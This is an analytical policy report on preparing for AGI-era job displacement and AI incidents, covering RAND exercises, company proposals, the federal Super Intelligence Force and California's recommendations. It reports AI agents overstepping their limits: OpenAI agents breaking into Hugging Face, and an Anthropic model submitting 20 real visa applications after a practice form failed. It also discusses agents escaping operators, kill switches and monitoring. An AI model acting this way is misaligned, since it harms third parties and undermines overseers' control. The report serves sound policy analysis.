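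Players saw a conflict between competing with China and protecting stability in the United States. Adopting AI faster could help the country keep up, but would put people out of work sooner and give workers and institutions less time to adjust. Slower adoption might leave the country with less wealth and influence.

RAND's summary calls this tension "unresolvable", but it reports only that the players found no easy answer. They had two hours and several other problems to discuss, so their failure doesn't show that no answer exists.

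How much a country loses by slowing down depends on whether it can catch up later. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. For example, an economy might grow by 5% a year with AGI and 2% without it. If the United States waited two years before adopting AGI and then grew at 5% like everyone else, its economy would remain about 6% smaller than if it had not waited. A government might accept that loss in exchange for two years to prepare. But if being ahead made the leader grow faster, the gap would widen every year, and the delay could do far more damage than the unrest it prevented.

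A possible compromise is to let AI help workers but not replace them. Sytsma, one of the four researchers behind the synthesis, has worked on economic models of this choice at RAND. In "Tool World", AI is only a tool that makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can do tasks on their own at least as well as people, and can copy themselves. Both are deliberate extremes, and a real policy would probably fall between them. A limit on replacing workers would cost the United States less if China adopted a similar one, so the compromise doesn't remove the rivalry.

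Governments could also allow companies to develop AI quickly and use it in defence and research, while giving employers a reason to replace office staff more gradually. This might preserve much of the country's technical lead. But AI companies need paying customers to fund their research, and businesses that want to cut their wage bill are likely to be among the best.

Another answer is to adopt AI quickly and pay the people who lose from it. The government would need the money, the legal authority and the payment system ready before the jobs disappeared. Most of the players' other proposals are about preparing these.

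### Watching the labour market

RAND recommends monitoring the labour market so that officials can see displacement as it happens. Official employment statistics take weeks to appear, and officials often revise them. Payroll companies and tax offices learn much sooner who received a wage.

The objection to faster data is that it would show people losing work without showing why. RAND acknowledges that even the best analysis gives a limited view of AI's effects on the labour market, and wants new ways to measure them. Employers may also stop hiring rather than dismiss workers, which would leave no dismissals to count.

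A fast system will also raise false alarms. Suppose officials track 400 occupations and raise an alarm whenever employment in one of them falls by 5% in three months. If ordinary business conditions cause such a fall in 2% of occupations, there will be eight false alarms each quarter. If AI causes the same fall in four others, only a third of the 12 alarms will be due to AI. Officials could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second quarter of losses, but that would delay their response by three months.

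A family that has lost its income needs money for rent whether AI or a recession caused the loss. Officials need to know the cause mainly to decide how long the help should last and whether to pay for retraining.

### Money that Congress approves in advance

The players also proposed emergency spending that the government would authorise in advance and that would start when job displacement crossed a threshold. For example, unemployment benefits might last six months longer once 3% of office workers had lost their jobs within a year.

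People outside RAND have discussed the same idea. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies and civil society groups, arranged a workshop with the Windfall Trust in Washington for 29 and 30 July 2026. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a plan for leaders from trade unions, industry and civil society to imagine themselves in two versions of 2030, one with slow change and one with fast change. They would then work backwards to decide what should start in 2026 to improve the outcome in either version. This last step resembles a Day After game, but with trade unions among the participants.

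Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop on these questions. Some groups proposed triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have historically created such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

American history mostly supports the sceptics but also gives some reason for hope. Congress extended unemployment benefits temporarily in the recessions of 1958 and 1961. In 1970, during another recession, it created a permanent programme, Extended Benefits, which starts automatically when unemployment in a state rises far enough. Congress passed the law only after several crises, but the trigger was then in place for later ones.

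That programme also shows how a trigger suited to a temporary recession can fail when workers are displaced permanently. Under its basic rule, a state qualifies for extra benefits if the share of insured workers drawing benefits is at least 5% and also at least 20% higher than the average for the same period in the previous two years. Suppose AI pushes the share from 2% to 6% and it stays there. The state qualifies in the first year, when the earlier average is 2%, and in the second, when it is 4%. In the third year the average is also 6%, so the extra benefits stop, although just as many people are out of work. States can adopt a different rule that avoids this.

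Members of Congress may also dislike giving up control over when the government spends money. But without a trigger, they have to keep voting while the crisis continues. The extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits during the pandemic expired at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%, because Congress had set an end date instead of tying the payments to economic conditions.

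### Trials of a different working life

RAND also recommends testing new ways for people to earn, contribute and receive support before a crisis makes careful debate impossible. Its examples are shorter working weeks, a universal basic income, national service and more paid care work.

A trial can show some practical things, such as how many people without bank accounts miss their payments, but it is much worse at showing what a permanent, nationwide policy would do. Giving 1,000 residents of a city $1,000 a month for two years costs $24 million. The recipients know the payments will end, so few will leave a good job, and their neighbours' wages and rents hardly change. Paying the same amount to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, around 60% of current federal revenue, and a trial of 1,000 people cannot show how the country would react to the taxes needed for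 that.

If AI reduced the amount of work in an office by a fifth, everyone could keep a job by working four days instead of five. But their pay would fall by a fifth unless the employer paid more per hour, and a higher hourly wage would make replacing them with AI more attractive. Shorter weeks work best where AI makes each worker more productive and employers can afford to share the gain.

Unlike a basic income alone, national service and care work would give people something useful to do as well as an income. But the government would have to pay many of the wages, and some redundant programmers would not be suited to caring for people with dementia.

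### Taxing AI companies across borders

The players' last economic proposal was that countries coordinate their AI taxes and related trade measures. Otherwise, companies could move their profits to wherever taxes were lowest and their operations wherever rules were weakest. A company with $100 billion in annual taxable profits would save $9 billion a year by moving them from a country with a 21% tax rate to one with a 12% rate. The second country would gain $12 billion a year in revenue, so it would have a strong reason to stay outside any agreement.

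Trade measures could reduce that reward. A country might charge foreign AI companies a fee on sales to its citizens unless they paid a minimum rate of tax somewhere. The companies' home government might well respond with tariffs, and a small country that depended on the companies' systems would struggle to keep the fee.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15% for large multinational companies, so coordination is possible. But in June 2025 the other members of the G7 accepted that American multinationals should be exempt from the main parts of the scheme. Many of the companies that a tax on AI would need to reach are American. The United States has less reason to want the revenue from such a tax shared than the countries that buy from those companies do, and those countries can't easily collect the tax without American consent.

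## 2024–2026: what the companies have rehearsed and published

The American companies that an AI tax would have to reach also practise for incidents, plan for the political reaction to a disaster, and publish proposals for the economy. They have published a lot about the economy but very little about their incident exercises and political planning, so outsiders can judge their ideas on tax and unemployment much better than their readiness for an emergency.

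### Drills for an incident

On 13 June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI specialists from agencies and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to CISA. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that all three companies took part.

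CISA did not reveal what the incident was. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios only that it involved threats they were already seeing. The threats they were seeing in 2024 are unlikely to have included anything like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

CISA then drafted a playbook and tested it in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. It published the finished version, an example of the new playbooks that RAND's players kept asking for, in January 2025.

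The playbook covers only how companies and government share information about attacks that target or use AI systems, and sharing is voluntary. Suppose a company discovers on a Friday evening that someone has tampered with an AI system that schedules operations in 200 hospitals. If it tells CISA that night, the agency can warn the hospitals before Monday's operations. But if the company is about to sign a large contract and prefers to investigate quietly first, the playbook doesn't require it to report the tampering.

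Some companies have promised to hold drills of their own in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle dangerous models. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year so that staff could practise responding to fast-moving emergencies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to exercises for incidents such as the theft of a model's weights, the discovery of a serious way around a model's safeguards, and a pause in training because a model had become too capable. All of these concern security or control. Companies write the frameworks themselves and revise them often, so a promise in one version may be missing from the next.

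In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of potential scenarios (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The statement leaves out what the scenarios are, how often the teams meet and whether OpenAI has changed anything as a result. A company could publish some of this without helping an attacker. For example, it might report that staff took six hours in one drill to find every server running an escaped model, and forty minutes in the next. Outsiders would then know that the drills happened and that the company had improved.

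### Planning for a public revolt

OpenAI gave that statement for an article about a different activity. According to Curi's unnamed sources, top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what would happen if a catastrophe turned the public and politicians against AI. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or by October 2027.

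Very little of this is on the record. OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a revolt, Congress or new laws, so it doesn't confirm the most striking part of the article. Curi doesn't say how many executives are involved or whether anyone plays a role, so the planning could range from a few meetings to a full tabletop exercise.

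The planners reportedly assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November 2026 midterm elections and, after a catastrophe, move quickly to shut AI down. They expected Congress to struggle, because many members know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on building data centres, and anyone can already download models capable of doing harm. The companies are therefore mainly educating members of Congress. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

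Some of this education has already started. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities, Axios reported. Members of the committee took part in the CSIS exercise on Taiwan that July.

Writing a plan before a crisis can work. In April 2008, two US Treasury officials wrote a memo known as "Break the Glass" on what the government could do if the banking crisis got much worse. In October, Congress approved a $700 billion rescue that drew on it. A Democratic aide mentioned that crisis to Curi as a time when the parties cooperated. But the 2008 plan came from inside the government, and after an AI disaster, the first draft of the law might have come from the company that caused the disaster.

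A required "kill switch" on advanced AI shows why this matters. The idea has support in both parties and from some companies, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. A company that runs its models only on its own servers could comply fairly easily, but one that lets people download its models could not, because it doesn't control the copies. Executives at the first company could sincerely recommend the law as a safety measure while expecting it to remove several competitors. A member of Congress voting in the week after a blackout would have little time to work out how much of the law was about safety.

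In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". Notch was objecting to the swarm, but a criminal who used AI to bring down one large payment network could provoke much the same anger in Congress, so the executives' planning might be sensible even if Notch is right.

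The recent attack that Curi describes was serious, but much smaller than the one the executives fear, which would leave customers unable to use their money. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. The forecast of a "major event" within a year is hard to check, because the people who made it could later count an attack of either size as one.

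The crisis in this planning starts with an attack, as in most of RAND's games, and nothing in Curi's account suggests that the executives have prepared for anger about jobs. That anger may come before any catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that a 20-year-old man had been charged with firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had carried a manifesto naming AI executives as targets.

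### Twenty ideas from OpenAI

The companies' economic work is much easier to find. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals about a move towards superintelligence. Superintelligence does not yet exist, as Bloomberg Government noted in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* is more evenly balanced than most of the exercises, with 11 ideas about the economy and nine about safety and the control of AI. OpenAI's policy and research teams developed the ideas together. OpenAI calls them exploratory and mentions no exercise behind them, so this is a tentative position paper.

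OpenAI wants to shift taxes towards capital and gains from AI. It would let workers keep benefits such as health care when they change jobs, and turn some productivity gains into better pay or shorter hours. The safety net would expand automatically once disruption passed a set threshold, which is close to what RAND's players proposed.

OpenAI also suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share of the growth from AI. To pay 260 million American adults $1,000 each per year, a fund earning 5% annually would need about $5.2 trillion, roughly what the federal government collects in a year. Building a fund that large from taxes would take a long time, so it would probably do little for people who lost their jobs in the first few years.

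OpenAI proposes "model containment playbooks", coordinated plans for limiting the harm from a dangerous or uncontrolled system. It also wants companies to report failures and near misses to the authorities. In July, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, which is the kind of event such a playbook would cover.

OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and opened a workshop in Washington to continue the discussion. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by 9 June, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It is unclear whether Congress will take up any of the ideas. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) noted that Congress tends to get stuck on technology laws, including those on privacy and social media.

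### Anthropic's three levels of job loss

In October 2025 Anthropic published nine economic policy ideas, grouped into three levels by how badly AI damages employment. The ideas came from economists and other policy experts, some of whom had attended a symposium in Washington. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) describes them as starting points that do not necessarily represent the company's views.

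In June 2026 the company published a framework that does represent its views (Anthropic, 2026). It ties the three levels to US unemployment rates of about 5%, about 10%, and above the historical peaks. Neither document came from an exercise.

| Severity | Ideas from experts, 2025 | Anthropic's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Training subsidies, tax breaks for retraining, fewer corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for data centres | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
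| Moderate | Aid for workers displaced by AI, taxes on computing power or AI output | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules that slow displacement |
| Severe | Public funds that own stakes in AI, a value-added tax, a tax on business wealth | Long-term income support, with new taxes and a basic income still under study |

One of the 2025 proposals would start aid for displaced workers at about $700 million a year, similar to the funding of an earlier federal programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. If AI displaced a million people in a year, that would come to $700 each, or less than two weeks of unemployment benefits at $450 a week. The proposal does allow the budget to grow with displacement, so much would depend on how quickly Congress approved the increases.

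The 2026 framework also calls for several things to be in place beforehand, including better statistics on how firms use AI, a small government unit to watch for warning signs, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. It places investment accounts at the mild level because the money needs years to grow. At the moderate level, Anthropic would support rules that slow the replacement of workers, though they would presumably reduce its sales. It insists that the rules apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others.

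The 2025 document listed taxes on computing power or AI output at the moderate level, and Anthropic wrote that they deserved serious study even though they would reduce its profits. The 2026 framework lists levies on AI use only at the severe level, among several options that the company is not yet ready to advocate. The earlier list was never Anthropic's policy, so the change doesn't break a promise. The new framework also suggests funding the investment accounts partly with shares in AI companies. But it proposes no new tax on those companies at 10% unemployment, when the government would be paying for much larger benefits.

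The framework is vague about when the severe level begins. Anthropic's economists, Korinek and colleagues, modelled an extreme scenario in which almost one in five workers in mental occupations is unemployed by 2030. These occupations employ about 62% of American workers in 2026, so the unemployed workers would make up roughly 12% of the workforce. American unemployment reached 10.8% in 1982, 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. The scenario is therefore severe if the threshold is the 1982 peak, but moderate if it is the 2020 or 1933 peak. If it is classed as moderate, a government following the framework might not consider new taxes even though labour's share of national income had fallen by a quarter.

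Anthropic tells governments to watch labour's share of national income, wages and other signs besides unemployment, but it gives no thresholds for them. A threshold for labour's share would depend on how the share is measured. The economists' model starts with workers receiving 60% of national income, while Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) put their share at a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, presumably on a different definition. The Axios figure would already have triggered a threshold of 55%, but the model's starting figure would not.

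### A model that leaves out policy

In September 2026 Anthropic turned the economists' model into a public website where people can enter their own assumptions about AI and see the projected effect on the American economy. It also asked 10,980 Americans what they believe about AI. The typical respondent's answers implied an economy 10% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, with unemployment around 5%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about one in ten had views that fit the extreme scenario.

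The website lists criticisms from the economists who read a draft of the technical report. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model also doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives only a rough idea of what losing a job would cost them.

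Alex Imas and Ben Moll, one of those reviewers, have dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that Moll thinks growth that fast would require five things to go right. AI would have to spread much faster than earlier technologies and start improving itself. People would have to keep spending on whatever it made cheap, and there would have to be enough demand for all the extra output. And no major cyber incident could scare off customers and investors.

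If these five were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. They are probably not independent, because AI that improved itself would also be more attractive to businesses, so the true chance could be quite a bit higher. Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, also expects AI to spread more slowly than most people assume, although he thinks the technology will keep improving very fast.

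The model's most important omission for governments is policy. A finance ministry can use the website to see how far wages in mental occupations might fall, but it can't add Anthropic's wage insurance or longer unemployment benefits and see who would be better off. Anthropic says the model will inform its future policy ideas, but the first version can't test the ideas the company published in June.

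The model also leaves out catastrophes, while the executives in Curi's article are apparently planning for almost nothing else. High unemployment and a catastrophe could easily happen together. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and an attack that stopped bank transfers for two weeks would stop their benefits. Anthropic published its economic framework alongside a separate one on advanced AI, which covers independent testing and government powers to block dangerous systems. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the two frameworks as two sides of the same challenge, but a benefits office hit by a cyberattack would need a plan that combines them.

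In 2025 Anthropic committed $10 million to its programme on AI and the economy, and in 2026 it announced an initial $200 million for research on jobs and the economy, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*. Some of that money could pay economists to test the June policies against the September scenarios.

### What only the companies know

Nearly all of this work comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft hosted and took part in the 2024 exercise, but Curi doesn't say whether Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon are among the other companies planning for a revolt. Google DeepMind advertised in 2025 for a researcher to study what comes after AGI, including its effects on the economy. Microsoft has an AI Economy Institute that tracks how quickly people take up AI. The advertisement and the institute show interest in the subject, but not whether executives at those companies have ever had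 to decide, even in a game, what to do if their products put millions of people out of work.

The best argument for listening to the companies is that they know things nobody else does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future ones months ahead. Officials who ignored the companies would be planning for outdated AI.

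AI companies know more about their models than governments do, partly because they disclose so little. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Governments could learn much of what they are missing by testing models themselves or requiring companies to disclose more, without taking the companies' advice on what the law should be.

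Knowing a model well doesn't make someone an expert on its economic effects. Moll suspects that AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. He compares them to the German industrialists of 2022, who knew their factories well but overestimated how much losing Russian gas would hurt the country.

The companies have money at stake too. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI published its proposals when it faced growing competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who read a paper on how to share the wealth from superintelligence also learn that the company expects a lot of it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI 2026), which campaigns for less regulation, instead fears that plans like OpenAI's would entangle business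 with government and produce something like a federal cartel.

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* accepts that it is fair to suspect OpenAI of self-interest, but considers the company's proposals more comprehensive than anything from public bodies. That comparison is at least partly true. The British government's scenarios describe the future in far more detail than OpenAI's paper, but they deliberately contain no British policy. If governments still have no policies of their own when a crisis comes, they will probably adopt whatever proposals are available, and the companies' will be among the most complete.

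The companies disagree, which gives legislators some protection. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described rival plans for superintelligence circulating in Washington that August, with some companies arguing that safety comes from spreading powerful AI and others that it comes from containing it. If a company that gives its models away and one that keeps its models private both say that AI can now hack into power stations, Congress has good reason to believe them. But Congress should treat their advice on which kind of model to ban, or who should pay the taxes, like any other industry's lobbying.

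## Autumn 2026: what governments did with the findings

In mid-2026, AI agents that companies were testing got into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

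Several exercises had included AI agents acting on their own. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the agents had killed 26 people before the game began, and in the British Open Frontier scenario, agents occasionally escape their operators. But none of the RAND games described above started with a company's own test going wrong. Their players faced an obvious emergency and wanted to know who was behind it. The real incidents were easy to miss, and officials depended on the company to report them. A president would not call a meeting of the Principals Committee about 20 visa forms, though the same behaviour could have done real harm on a website where hospitals order drugs.

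### A pledge that investors might enforce

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, they promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do and how they behave. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reported, but signing was voluntary and the accord seems to have no legal force.

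Some officials think it will work anyway. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports their view that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival ordinary regulation. If an auditor warns a company's board that its model can escape from tests, but the company tells investors that its controls are sound, the investors can sue for having been misled if an escape then cuts the share price by 20%. This gives executives a good reason to take audits seriously, especially at Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public.

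Securities law protects investors, though. It would not help a hospital whose computers the model had damaged, and a company that disclosed a dangerous flaw in the model could keep running it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

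Clayton's job includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. Under the charter reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's members will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. They will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches. Their report to Trump must cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation.

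The White House's AI task force has 120 days to write its report. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this period began when the members adopted their charter on 15 October, so the deadline is about 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement, the report would be due on 1 February.

Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that Clayton's panel will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". This could be a serious limit, because RAND's players repeatedly doubted that the government could shut down infected machines. Better coordination between agencies won't give officials that power if no law does. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority of its own. Clayton has said that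 the group will consider what Congress could do, so it may still recommend a law.

Whether it does will depend partly on an argument inside the administration. Curi says that Wiles and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, have quietly encouraged some oversight. Michael and David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, worry more that regulation would slow the companies down or reduce competition among them. Under the new arrangement, Michael is designing the system through which companies report incidents, and Sacks is leading a study of the risks.

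### What it had done by November

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Anthropic visa applications prompted the Force's first "action". Its leaders told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes their warning that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the first formal meeting, on 15 October.

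A company told to report incidents "immediately" must still decide what counts as an incident. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a week, and in 1% of them an agent accesses a real website. If it reports all 100 cases, officials will struggle to find the two that matter. If it reports only the two it considers serious, the government is again relying on the company's judgement. The European officials who played FlowGPT wanted thresholds agreed before a crisis, and this reporting system will need them too.

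The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train AI. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that had written the 2025 playbook. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to deal with foreign agents, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

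When the Force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on the unfinished national standards for reporting. The members also discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and other essential services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. That fear is reasonable, because a power company that reports a break-in may also reveal that it ignored a known weakness for a year, and its customers could use the report against it in court. A 2015 law gives some protection to companies that share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026. If Congress let it lapse, companies would have less reason to report attacks at a time when the government was asking them to report more.

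Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority he would have, or whether he would review the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, said the plan lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

### The Treasury's seat and the Labor Department's reports

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent would be a member of the Force, along with Vice President JD Vance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also on it. But Bessent leads none of its committees, and the interest in AI that Curi describes concerns the review of models, not how the government would replace lost income tax.

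The US AI task force mostly leaves jobs to others. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees. Michael leads one on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton said that effects on workers and the economy would be reported to the Department of Labor. The science advisers' risk study has a similar focus, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and dual-use threats, and control of AI models.

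If this were an exercise, this report would class it as military, even though a Treasury Secretary takes part. It began after agents broke into other people's systems, its chair runs the intelligence agencies, and its committees deal with attacks and wrongdoing. Trump's list of people to consult includes consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, but not trade unions.

The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* describes a research body with 41 founding partners that combines public and private data to study how AI is changing jobs, skills and productivity. The White House had called for a hub like this in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and wanted it to plan for several possible levels of impact. The hub could help officials notice if 3% of office workers lost their jobs in a year. Congress would have to approve longer benefits for those workers, and new taxes to pay for them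 would need both Congress and the Treasury.

### California goes further

California has gone further than the federal government, partly because many of the companies are based there. After the summer's attacks, Governor Gavin Newsom asked four experts how the state should update its AI safety laws. They included Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems.

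Their recommendations, published on 18 November, include letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer refuses to contain it. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate beforehand that they could shut one down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The demonstration may prove more useful than the power to order a shutdown, because the state could require a company that was slow to shut down its system to improve before an emergency. Neither measure would help much with an agent that had already copied itself to servers abroad.

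The experts also want developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. The current limit, set by a 2025 state law, SB 53, is 15 days. If an escaped agent were on ten servers when its developer discovered it, and that number doubled every three days, it would be on about 16 servers after 48 hours and 320 after 15 days.

The reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a shorter limit wouldn't help with breakouts that nobody notices for months. SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly, largely in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the visa applications probably wouldn't qualify. The experts recommend reporting more kinds of incident. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements this law affects AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

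Independent testing is further along. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors. The experts would make independent testing compulsory during training, development and deployment.

They also suggest that the state, rather than the company, could choose who tests a model. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. An auditor with three clients that each pay $5 million a year would lose a third of its income if a harsh report drove one of them away. If the state assigned the work, the client couldn't retaliate by switching auditors.

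One recommendation concerns superintelligence in its usual, stronger sense. It would let California limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario begins with this kind of automation. If the share of computing power used this way rose from 5% to 40% in six months, the state would have some warning. However, a company might move the work elsewhere if only California imposed a limit.

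None of these recommendations is law. California's legislators could propose bills from 7 December, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the one to decide whether to sign them.

### Britain's risk register

For each sudden emergency in the British government's National Risk Register, officials describe a reasonable worst case, estimate how likely and how damaging it would be, and make a department responsible for preparing. The 2023 edition treated AI as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually changes or worsens other dangers. Neither that edition nor the January 2025 edition gave loss of control of an AI system its own entry as a sudden emergency.

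If an AI agent escaped from a company's servers and started shutting down hospital computers, hospitals should already have plans for running without them, because the register includes cyberattacks. Those plans would work whoever was responsible, but they wouldn't tell officials how to get the agent switched off or who should call the American company that built it.

An entry would also need a probability, which GO-Science declined to give for its own scenarios. But the register covers other rare events that are hard to estimate, and its ratings are broad bands. A department can find out which contacts it lacks without knowing whether the chance is 1% or 3%.

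Mass unemployment caused by AI fits the register even less well, because it might build up over several years. GO-Science's scenarios and the new AI Economics Institute are better suited to studying it, but neither assigns a department to prepare for it.

### What became of four recommendations

Players and researchers in the exercises kept recommending playbooks, incident reporting, independent evaluation of AI models, and economic tools that a government could use quickly. By late 2026, governments had adopted something under the first three headings, while on the fourth the new bodies only do research:

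| Recommendation | What exists | Is it compulsory? | Evidence that an exercise led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playbooks | CISA's playbook of January 2025 and the federal practices of October 2026 | No | Strong for the CISA playbook, which the agency tested in an exercise |
| Incident reporting | SB 53 in California, the EU's AI Act, and a federal system still in development | Yes in California and the EU | Weak: the visa incident prompted the federal demand, and the EU law predates RAND's AGI games |
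| Independent evaluation | Voluntary reviews at the US Commerce Department, the UK's AI Security Institute, and California's laws on auditors | Mostly not | Weak: the British institute dates from 2023, before most of the games |
| Emergency economic tools | Research at the AI Workforce Hub and the AI Economics Institute | No | Weak: the White House announced its plan for the hub early in RAND's economic series |

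CISA's playbook is the clearest success. But CISA both ran the exercises and had to write the playbook, which covered something it already handled, sharing information about cyberattacks. The players in RAND's exercises, by contrast, wanted plans that would need several departments and sometimes a new law.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These requirements cover part of what the officials playing FlowGPT later asked for, but the reports go to Brussels, so a national cabinet might still learn of an incident late. The American reviews have already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi, but companies can refuse to take part.

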